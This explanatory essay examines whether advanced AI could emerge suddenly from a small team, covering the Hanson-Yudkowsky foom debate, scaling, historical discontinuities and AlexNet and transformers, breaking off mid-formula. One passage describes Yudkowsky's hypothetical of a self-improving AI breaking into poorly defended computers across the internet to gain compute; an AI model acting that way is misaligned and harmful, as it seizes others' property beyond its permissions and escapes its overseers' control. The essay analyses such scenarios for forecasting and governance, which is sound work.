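# Could advanced AI arrive suddenly from a small team? Discontinuous progress and the role of compute

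## The question, the terms and the main positions

The companies that build the most capable AI systems train them on thousands of specialised chips, at a cost few other organisations can afford. Researchers have argued for years about whether this much hardware and money is necessary. Some think that computing power accounts for most of the difference between weak and strong AI systems. Others think that the field is missing an idea, and that whoever finds it could do without most of the hardware. The question is whether a team of ten people with a few graphics processors (chips first designed for drawing images, which also suit the arithmetic of AI) could build a system that overtakes those of laboratories spending billions of dollars.

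The economist Robin Hanson doubts that advanced AI could arrive suddenly from a small team. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he describes what would have to happen. A small team with a single AI system would start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale", find one big innovation in software architecture, and then progress quickly.

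### Four claims inside the question

That story combines four claims: progress is sudden, it comes from a few people, it needs little compute (computing work), and rivals cannot copy it quickly. Any one of these can be true while others are false, but people tend to accept or reject the story as a whole.

The atomic bomb arrived suddenly, and it took a vast industrial effort. The physicist Edward Teller recalled Niels Bohr saying in 1939 that nobody could separate the rare form of uranium without turning the country into a gigantic factory. Years later, at Los Alamos, Bohr told him that the Americans had done just that. Gwern Branwen quotes the story in discussing AI in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

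A small team can be far ahead without sudden progress following. In 1968 the engineer Douglas Engelbart and his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson recounts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and the ideas had their effect through other people.

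An AI discovery that takes few resources may not stay with the team that made it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inventing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about as much data and compute as researchers already had. Its inventors published the design in 2017, and everyone else could then use it.

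GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, was expensive for its field and used a known design, yet rivals were slow to follow. A few months later, Branwen could find no new model of the same type even a tenth as large, although Google and its laboratory DeepMind had the hardware, the money and the people. He thought they didn't believe it was worth doing. A few months is a short time to judge by, but the example shows that a lead can rest on something other than a secret. Branwen also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work at all. Wiener expected that once the world knew this, others would need only a few years to build one.

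### Terms

Compute means the computing work that trains or runs an AI system, or the hardware that does the work. Researchers measure training compute in total FLOP and hardware speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A training run is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a body of data.

Branwen puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second for 3,640 days. A handful of good recent graphics processors can together sustain very roughly that speed, so the team of ten would need about ten years to repeat this 2020 training run with 2020 methods.

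It would not use them, of course. Algorithmic progress is the name for better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute combines this with the hardware: it is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some chosen baseline. A developer who uses ten times the compute, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. The small team can in principle get the same thirtyfold from ideas alone. But if a laboratory has ten thousand times the team's hardware, the team needs methods more than ten thousand times as efficient to get ahead, and it needs the laboratory not to adopt them. (The multiplication also assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, which is often false.)

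A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, size and data. It does not predict what a given drop in error will let the model do. When Branwen asked in 2020 what a further drop would bring, he answered that he did not know and that he knew of no one who did.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The research group AI Impacts cites two definitions of its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses elapsed time: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is a strange word for this, since a doubling in four years would already be far faster than any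 growth the world economy has known. Here it means smooth, and a smooth takeoff could well finish earlier than an abrupt one, as the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues.

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips large enough to run a new method at great scale as soon as someone discovers it.

### The scale view

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did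 more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that researchers work as if their compute were fixed, so they add human knowledge, which helps at once. But the price of computation keeps falling, and over slightly more than the length of a project, methods that can use more of it become more effective. Search and learning are the two methods he thinks seem to scale this way without limit.

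The essay is about which methods perform best. It doesn't settle whether a small team could suddenly develop advanced AI, though people often cite it as if it did. Someone still had to think of those methods, and small teams also benefit from falling chip prices.

Branwen develops the scale view further by distinguishing two hypotheses. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design they can enlarge uniformly, they need only train bigger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way for the network to do its task. The weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that large networks matter but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were copying a brain one module at a time. Branwen took GPT-3 as strong evidence for the first hypothesis. Its design was about two years old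 and it was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, an ability nobody had built into it.

If the scale view is right, capability should follow spending, and outsiders should be able to see a large advance coming in orders for chips and electricity. Neither of the other positions implies this. The same assumption underlies what *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls compute-centric forecasts, which project AI progress from trends in processing power and hardware investment. Events since 2020 have supported the scale view. Branwen had asked whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race towards models a hundred times larger, trained on many kinds of data, and an October 2025 note in the essay gives the answer as "Roughly, yes." This is good evidence that scaling works,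 but weaker evidence that nothing else would, because few people with money have spent comparable sums on other approaches.

### The small-team view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued the opposite case against Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and again before an audience in 2011. At the 2011 event, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario he had in mind. In this scenario, a programming team much like the hopeful ones of that time gains some deep new insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI's abilities then rise very fast, which both men called "foom".

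The rise depends on feedback, which Yudkowsky illustrates with simple mathematics. If a system improves at a constant rate *m*, its ability after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If every gain also speeds up the next one, so that d*y*/d*t* = *my*, ability grows exponentially, as *y* = e^(*mt*), like compound interest. He says human technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same. Once the technology being improved also does the research, he expects progress either to peter out or to become much faster than exponential. He thinks a smooth path between the two is unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

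A hardware overhang is a large supply of existing computing power that an AI could quickly start using. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that improves so slowly that its next planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. If ten thousand times the compute makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and each later improvement to its code runs on far more machines. In this scenario, a small amount of compute is enough only for the initial discovery, and the AI acquires much more soon afterwards.

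In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay with one project because AI programs did not share what they had learned. Each team wrote its own code on its own design, and no one could buy ready-made knowledge to add to a program. This argument has held up poorly. By 2020 Branwen was describing models like GPT-3 as components that could be built into other systems to give them an understanding of language and the world, and Sastry and colleagues list trained models among the things that developers can easily share. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson had defended and Yudkowsky dismissed. A later comparison of their forecasts, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges Yudkowsky plainly right about that.

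Only the small-team view predicts that a system could go from unimpressive to dominant without a large build-up of hardware or an upheaval in the economy beforehand. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher with an interest in neuroscience, revisited this scenario in 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*.

### The gradualist view

Hanson's reply begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in secret, use them to build better tools, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He argues that Engelbart's team came as close to this as anyone has. It had the right ideas early, a skilled staff and tools that helped to make tools, but it did not take over any industry. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community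 of builders and users. He asks why AI should be different.

Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how strongly a system's output feeds back into the system, and that in Engelbart's case the feedback was too weak. Hanson was also unpersuaded by the mathematics. He argued that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up and slow one another down, and the sum is usually steady exponential growth. A single feedback loop can produce an explosion only if it is much stronger than everything that dampens it. He guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure and proposed some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. This version is less extreme, though neither man had measurements to support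 his estimate.

Hanson expects great change. He notes that the world economy grew many times faster after the arrival of farming and then industry, but that the first people to adopt each gained only a modest advantage, because others copied them and traded with them. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he objects to the idea of a sudden local takeoff because innovation "is rarely that lumpy". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how probable such a takeoff was, but he told the audience in 2011 that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to work on the possibility.

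Christiano's version of gradualism is mainly about suddenness, while Hanson's is mainly about concentration. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Christiano expects the second because, as he writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist. The gradualists' distinctive prediction is that whoever builds the first overwhelming system will build it in a world already full of slightly worse ones. Gradualism does not imply that powerful AI is far off. In November 2026 Christiano warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

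Many people now hold a mixture of these positions. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that superintelligence will follow quickly. This view keeps Yudkowsky's feedback loop but doesn't require a small team, since the loop could just as well run inside a company with an enormous stock of chips.

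How much compute advanced AI requires affects whether governments can control it by regulating chips. Sastry and colleagues think compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain and large clusters of them are hard to hide. They also advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing, so these controls would miss a dangerous system if ten people could build it with a few processors.

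## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Researchers can check Hanson's claim that innovation is rarely lumpy against the history of other technologies. Katja Grace and her colleagues tried to do so in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). They looked for discontinuities, which are jumps in some measure of progress far above what the past trend predicted. Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, they found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its past rate.

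### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers began by asking for examples, and received about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and questions on Facebook and Quora. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported an offer of $50 to $500 for strong historical cases. For each case they pursued, the researchers looked for a measurable quantity with records going back far enough to show a trend. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, one measure was the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day.

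They expressed the size of a jump in years. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the machine has arrived 95 years early. For any trend that rises in a straight line, the rule is:

years early = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly gain − years since the last record

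For an exponential trend, the same rule works on the logarithms of the records. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and accepts a faster rate as the new normal only after two fast results in a row. Because the rule subtracts the waiting time, a century's worth of progress that arrives all at once after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump.

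A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large one is at least 100. A robust discontinuity is one that a researcher judged a clear departure from an established trend. This judgement matters because sparse or erratic records can produce very large numbers that mean little. For example, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, quite possibly because nobody knows what came before them. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, the researchers judged only 20 robust, and 14 of those were also large. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can affect several trends.

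| Year | Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
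| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
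| 1987 | A ceramic of yttrium, barium and copper | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these events changed the world and others hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace (2020) could tell in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it because he thought it would be good. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

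### How often jumps happened

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year and accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

A rate of one in a thousand per year gives a chance of about 1% per decade. Dividing the number of jumps by the total years across all the trends gives a much lower rate of about 0.02% a year, or 0.2% per decade. This rate is lower because some of the trends begin thousands of years ago, and those long, thinly recorded stretches make up most of the total.

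Neither figure transfers easily to AI. The researchers chose trends they suspected of containing jumps, so they describe their frequencies as something like an upper bound. But poor early data bias the frequencies downward. A jump in the Middle Ages may have left no record, or too few earlier records for anyone to call it robust, and those centuries still count as years without a jump. Most of the discontinuities the researchers found came after 1800.

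The chance of a large jump should arguably be measured per unit of progress instead of per year, since a decade of AI research brings far more progress than a decade of pyramid building did. If a particular level of ability, such as rough parity with humans, lies at a random point along the path of progress, the chance that a large jump crosses it is closer to 14% than 1%. The 14% figure comes from the same hand-picked trends, so it is probably too high as well.

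Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. One was image recognition, where the program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The other was chess, where AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Ratings on the Elo scale, which compares players by their results against each other, rose in nearly a straight line. The one visible bump, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend and came when the testers introduced a strong new program and faster computers at the same time. Adrien (2024) found the line still straight in 2024, when the best program was rated 3,586, up from 1,631 at the start of the list.

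Kasparov's defeat in 1997 came during this steady climb in computer chess, though it looked sudden to most people. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, better software could have played as well on machines about ten years older, which amounts to a hardware overhang of two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Aeroplanes had been improving gradually, but the transatlantic flight of 1919 raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic by 351 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and the record rose from about 11 knots to about 26, or 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. The gain of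 80 knots equalled about 360 years of steamship progress. AI Impacts reports 351 years because it subtracts the nearly ten years that had passed since the last record.

Grace compares this with the aircraft the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Designers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years. The gains in speed all entered the Atlantic record in a single flight, once an aeroplane had the range to cross.

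This threshold mechanism needs a new technology that improves faster than the old one, and a minimum requirement that keeps it from competing until it is already well ahead. Physics strengthened the effect for missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start, and Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing takes about 7,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, so any missile that could make the crossing would break it by a huge margin. She adds that someone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have forecast this jump. Past Atlantic crossing speeds alone would not have been enough to predict it.

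AI Impacts also tentatively suggests that jumps tend to occur on measures that receive little attention. The transatlantic speed record offers weak support for this idea. Progress was smoothest in the Blue Riband years, when people were trying hard to break the record. Later aviators seem to have cared less about it, and it moved in larger steps.

### Nuclear weapons

For about a thousand years, explosives improved slowly. One measure of an explosive's power is how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5 and the best chemical explosive of 1942 about 1.85, a doubling roughly every 600 years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of 1945, scored about 4,500, a little over eleven doublings more. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* therefore puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

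The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made the inexpensive discovery behind the atomic bomb in a Berlin laboratory at the end of 1938, when they found that uranium nuclei could split. Physicists mostly came to believe that a bomb was possible from about 1939, and the first ones exploded in the summer of 1945. Building them took an industrial effort that Bohr had thought impossible. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 money, and about 90% of that went on factories and on producing the fissile material, so only a state could turn the discovery into a weapon. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until 1949.

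Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump mostly to physics rather than money. By weight, nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. With too little material, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that keeps it going is called the critical mass. Grace argues that this ruled out a weak first version, so there could be no nuclear weapons for centuries and then suddenly very powerful ones. By contrast, the first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only a little faster, and jet cars then kept improving.

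A reader objected that weak nuclear explosives are possible. A bomb made of poor plutonium fizzles, and the United States later built a weapon with the force of only ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that Grace meant power per weight, and that the small weapon is still similar to other nuclear bombs by that measure. AI Impacts' case study also ranks the gap between nuclear and chemical energy above the chain reaction as an explanation. The critical mass probably explains why nobody worked up from tiny bombs, but the energy gap accounts for most of the 7,000 years.

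The jump disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, both in 2014 dollars. Adding development costs, spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946, raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000. These figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no sudden drop in cost. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones.

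In a separate nuclear analogy, Yudkowsky has compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which quickly goes from inert to violently reactive as people add material. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this comparison has nothing to do with the history of explosives. The pile illustrates feedback within one system, and the 7,000-year figure is not evidence for or against such feedback.

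### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record was about 23 kelvin, and most physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30.

In 1985, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began studying compounds of barium, lanthanum and copper at IBM's laboratory in Zurich. The chemist Bernard Raveau had discovered these compounds shortly before. According to Université Paris-Saclay, they systematically varied the proportions of barium and lanthanum, and early in 1986 one mixture set a record temperature for superconductivity, which AI Impacts puts at 35 kelvin. Bednorz and Müller could not yet test for the Meissner effect, the expulsion of magnetic fields that is the surest proof of superconductivity,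 so they put the word "possible" in the title of their paper.

Almost nobody reacted to the paper at first. Garisto (2023) found that other papers did not cite it at all in the rest of 1986, then cited it more than a thousand times in 1987. Time quoted Douglas Finnemore, a physicist at Iowa State University, as saying that his group read the paper, held a meeting "and decided there was nothing to it." A group at the University of Tokyo checked the result and announced at a meeting in Boston in early December 1986 that it was real. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, thinks this is the moment most people in the field remember.

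After that, the race took weeks. The powder was easy to make, and laboratories around the world started making it. Early in 1987 Maw-Kuen Wu's team in Alabama and Paul Chu's in Houston replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin. Liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, was now cold enough to use as the coolant. APS's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* recounts that Wu's department paid for his team to fly to Houston to confirm the measurements, and that the paper was in print barely a month later. Chu kept the recipe to himself for about two weeks after reporting the result. In March physicists crowded into a marathon session that the press called the Woodstock of physics, and in the autumn Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize.

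AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* credits the Zurich discovery with 26 years of progress, a jump that AI Impacts did not judge robust. The larger jump came a year later, when the yttrium compound raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so this put it about 140 years ahead of the trend. This matters for the small-team view because the biggest gain from the new idea was made by a different group, working from a published paper, within months of the discovery's confirmation. That group needed little more than a furnace and some powders to improve greatly on the first ceramic superconductor. Fission also began with a few people and modest equipment, but putting it to use took several years of factory building, and a country that had done the building was hard to catch.

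Grace noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors fit it for a while: the record passed 100 kelvin within a year or so and 130 by 1993. Then progress at normal pressure almost stopped. According to *Houston researchers break 30 year superconductivity record* (2026), Chu and his colleague Liangzi Deng raised the record from 133 to 151 kelvin only in March 2026. That is about half a kelvin a year since 1993, hardly faster than before Bednorz and Müller. (Under enormous pressure other materials do better. Physics World's *Temperatures rising* describes one from 2015 that works at 203 kelvin.)

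### Sempere's estimate, and the quarrel over what to count

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' choice of cases. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had probably jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass a check as strict as AI Impacts' own, which left 4 out of 50, or roughly 10% rounded up.

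He then asked how long a technology takes to jump. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year, very close to AI Impacts' rate. But the earliest big jump on his list was printing, in 1450, and the next was petroleum, around 1850. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's origin if later, the average wait fell to 88 years. That implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. He thinks only about one in ten does, so the overall chance is again about 1% per decade.

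For AI, Sempere raised these numbers to a 30% chance that a large robust jump occurs at some point and a yearly rate of 2% if it does, or about 5% over ten years. He said he had no principled way to make the adjustment. One reason he gave for raising the numbers was that GPT-3 might have been a jump, but other forecasters immediately disputed that.

His guess of one third has some support. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies in which he saw big jumps, and had confirmed the jumps in three. But seven is a small sample, and his method depends heavily on his own impressions. His categories also vary in breadth. "Robotics", unlike "condoms", covers many technologies, any of which might have jumped.

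A deeper problem is that both studies' results depend on what they measure. Sempere counts the Wright brothers as a big jump because they made it possible for people to fly. AI Impacts looked at airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found one discontinuity, of 19 years, in 1956. Sempere also counts the printing press. AI Impacts found that book production sped up, from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, but its records are 50 or 100 years apart and the researchers would not call the jump robust. Sempere thought the modern transistor of 1959 might have been another jump, but critics replied that the growth in computation per dollar scarcely changed that year. Even when the measure is settled, the choice of curve matters. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially. But naval ships were growing faster than that, along a curve that rose towards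 infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them look larger in slow fields and smaller in fast ones. In 1874 a church tower in Hamburg became the tallest freestanding structure in existence by about five metres, which counted as more than a century of progress because the trend had been flat. In 1999 physicists slowed light nearly 6,000 times more than anyone had before, which counted as only 37 years because the field was already moving so fast. AI Impacts judged neither discontinuity robust. AI is also a fast field. One participant in the discussion of Sempere's estimate imagined a secret project in 2020 that spent ten thousand times as much as the largest known training runs. At the rate training compute had been growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead,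 too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds.

Other critics doubted that the exercise helps at all. One complained that, with enough digging, almost any development turns out to lie on some smooth curve that a few specialists were watching. The critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan, which had not been following it. This is a fair complaint about whether progress surprises people, but it has less force when the question is whether a small team could overtake its rivals, because those rivals are the specialists.

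### How far AI resembles these cases

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says its researchers have seen no argument that justifies putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) They treat the question as open.

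AI has thresholds like the Atlantic one. Suppose a job has fifty steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job correctly in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% reliability per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95% of the time. Steady gains in reliability would therefore make a useless system useful fairly quickly. An employer who looked only at finished jobs would see a jump, while a researcher who measured each step would see steady improvement, just as someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the missile. We can infer little from such a threshold about who will cross it first. If all laboratories are improving at a similar rate, they will cross it at about the same time.

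Nobody has found a gap in AI like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. Once physicists knew about fission, they could calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium held, years before anyone had a bomb. AI researchers have no comparable calculation showing that a particular untried method would be a thousand times better. They are more like superconductor researchers before 1986, when the accepted theory set too low a limit on the temperature at which materials could superconduct. A similar surprise is possible in AI, but the comparison gives no reason to expect one in any given decade.

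The amount of effort going into AI makes a large jump less likely. In AI Impacts' survey, discontinuities were most common in product features that developers were not mainly trying to improve, such as the size of ships. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Many well-paid people are trying to improve the main measures of AI ability, so they have probably found most of the easy gains. However, they have searched some areas much less than others, and may have missed easy gains there, just as others overlooked Raveau's compounds, which anyone could have tested.

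A new AI method would probably be closer to the superconductors than to the bomb in how quickly others could copy it. Rivals could test a published idea within weeks, without first having to obtain a scarce material like enriched uranium. AI differs from both cases because today's data centres already hold the chips on which a new method would run, whereas in 1939 no country had a stock of enriched uranium ready to exploit the discovery of fission. If the method needed those chips to reach its full strength, their owners could use it at once and the small team could not. A team that needed very few chips would not have this problem, and because AI moves so fast, it might need a lead of only a year or two rather than a jump of ten or a hundred years.

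## AlexNet and the transformer: inventions made on a few processors

AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017) are probably the best examples of inventions that changed AI but needed very little hardware. Researchers have since tried to measure how far ahead of its time AlexNet was and how much compute the transformer saves at different scales.

### AlexNet

AlexNet is a program that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The programs then labelled new photographs, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's top five guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*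 (2012) reports an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for playing video games. Even at full speed, the cards could have performed only about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. GPT-3's training used about 200,000 times as much compute.

The basic design was old. A convolutional network learns small visual patterns, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and looks for each of them everywhere in the image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* mentions LeNet, from 1998, as a pioneering example. The Toronto team mostly made the network bigger and used some tricks to make training at that size practical. Their network had 60 million parameters, too many to train in one card's memory, so they split it across two. They also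 used a simpler artificial neuron, which in a smaller test reached the same training error six times faster than the usual kind.

AlexNet does not fully support either side. Three people with two graphics cards beat everyone else, which supports the small-team view. But they relied on cards and photographs that they would not have had a few years earlier (ImageNet dates from 2009), and they wrote that their results could improve simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

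### A big margin and a small discontinuity

AlexNet seemed like a sudden advance because the rest of the field had stalled. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Most other teams had hand-designed the visual features their programs detected, while AlexNet learned its own. By the next contest, most of the leading entrants had switched to convolutional networks and the winner's error rate was about 12%, so the Toronto team's lead lasted roughly a year.

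By the measure used for ships and explosives, though, the jump was small. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses an error rate of 16.4%, AlexNet's score without extra photographs from outside the contest. The record had improved by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet improved it by another 9.4 a year later. That is nearly four years of progress at the old rate, so AlexNet was about three years early. A straight line fits error rates poorly, since going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. Using the logarithm of the error puts AlexNet four years early, and using the reciprocal puts it six years early. All three estimates fall short of even a moderate discontinuity.

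The contest had been running for only two years, so the "past trend" is a line through two points. If the 2011 winner had gained one percentage point instead of 2.4, the same AlexNet result would have been almost ten years early. An older contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005, but AI Impacts did not use its results to extend the trend. The finding is therefore weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth. It does rule out an enormous jump on this measure, and it fits the fact that others caught up quickly. (AlexNet was also still well short of people: the better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%.)

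### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, the leading translation programs were mostly recurrent neural networks, often of a type called LSTM, for long short-term memory. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, computing each new summary from the previous one. An LSTM adds learned gates that control what the summary keeps and drops.

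Recurrent networks read words in order, which is slow on modern hardware. A graphics processor is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. It also has trouble connecting distant words, because information from the first word must be preserved through every later update to affect how the network processes the last.

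Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. Their network, the transformer, compares every word directly with every other word. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, which stands for the information the word needs, a key, which stands for the information it can supply, and a value, which is the information itself. It multiplies the word's query by every key to get a set of scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of all the values using those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole step is:

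Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

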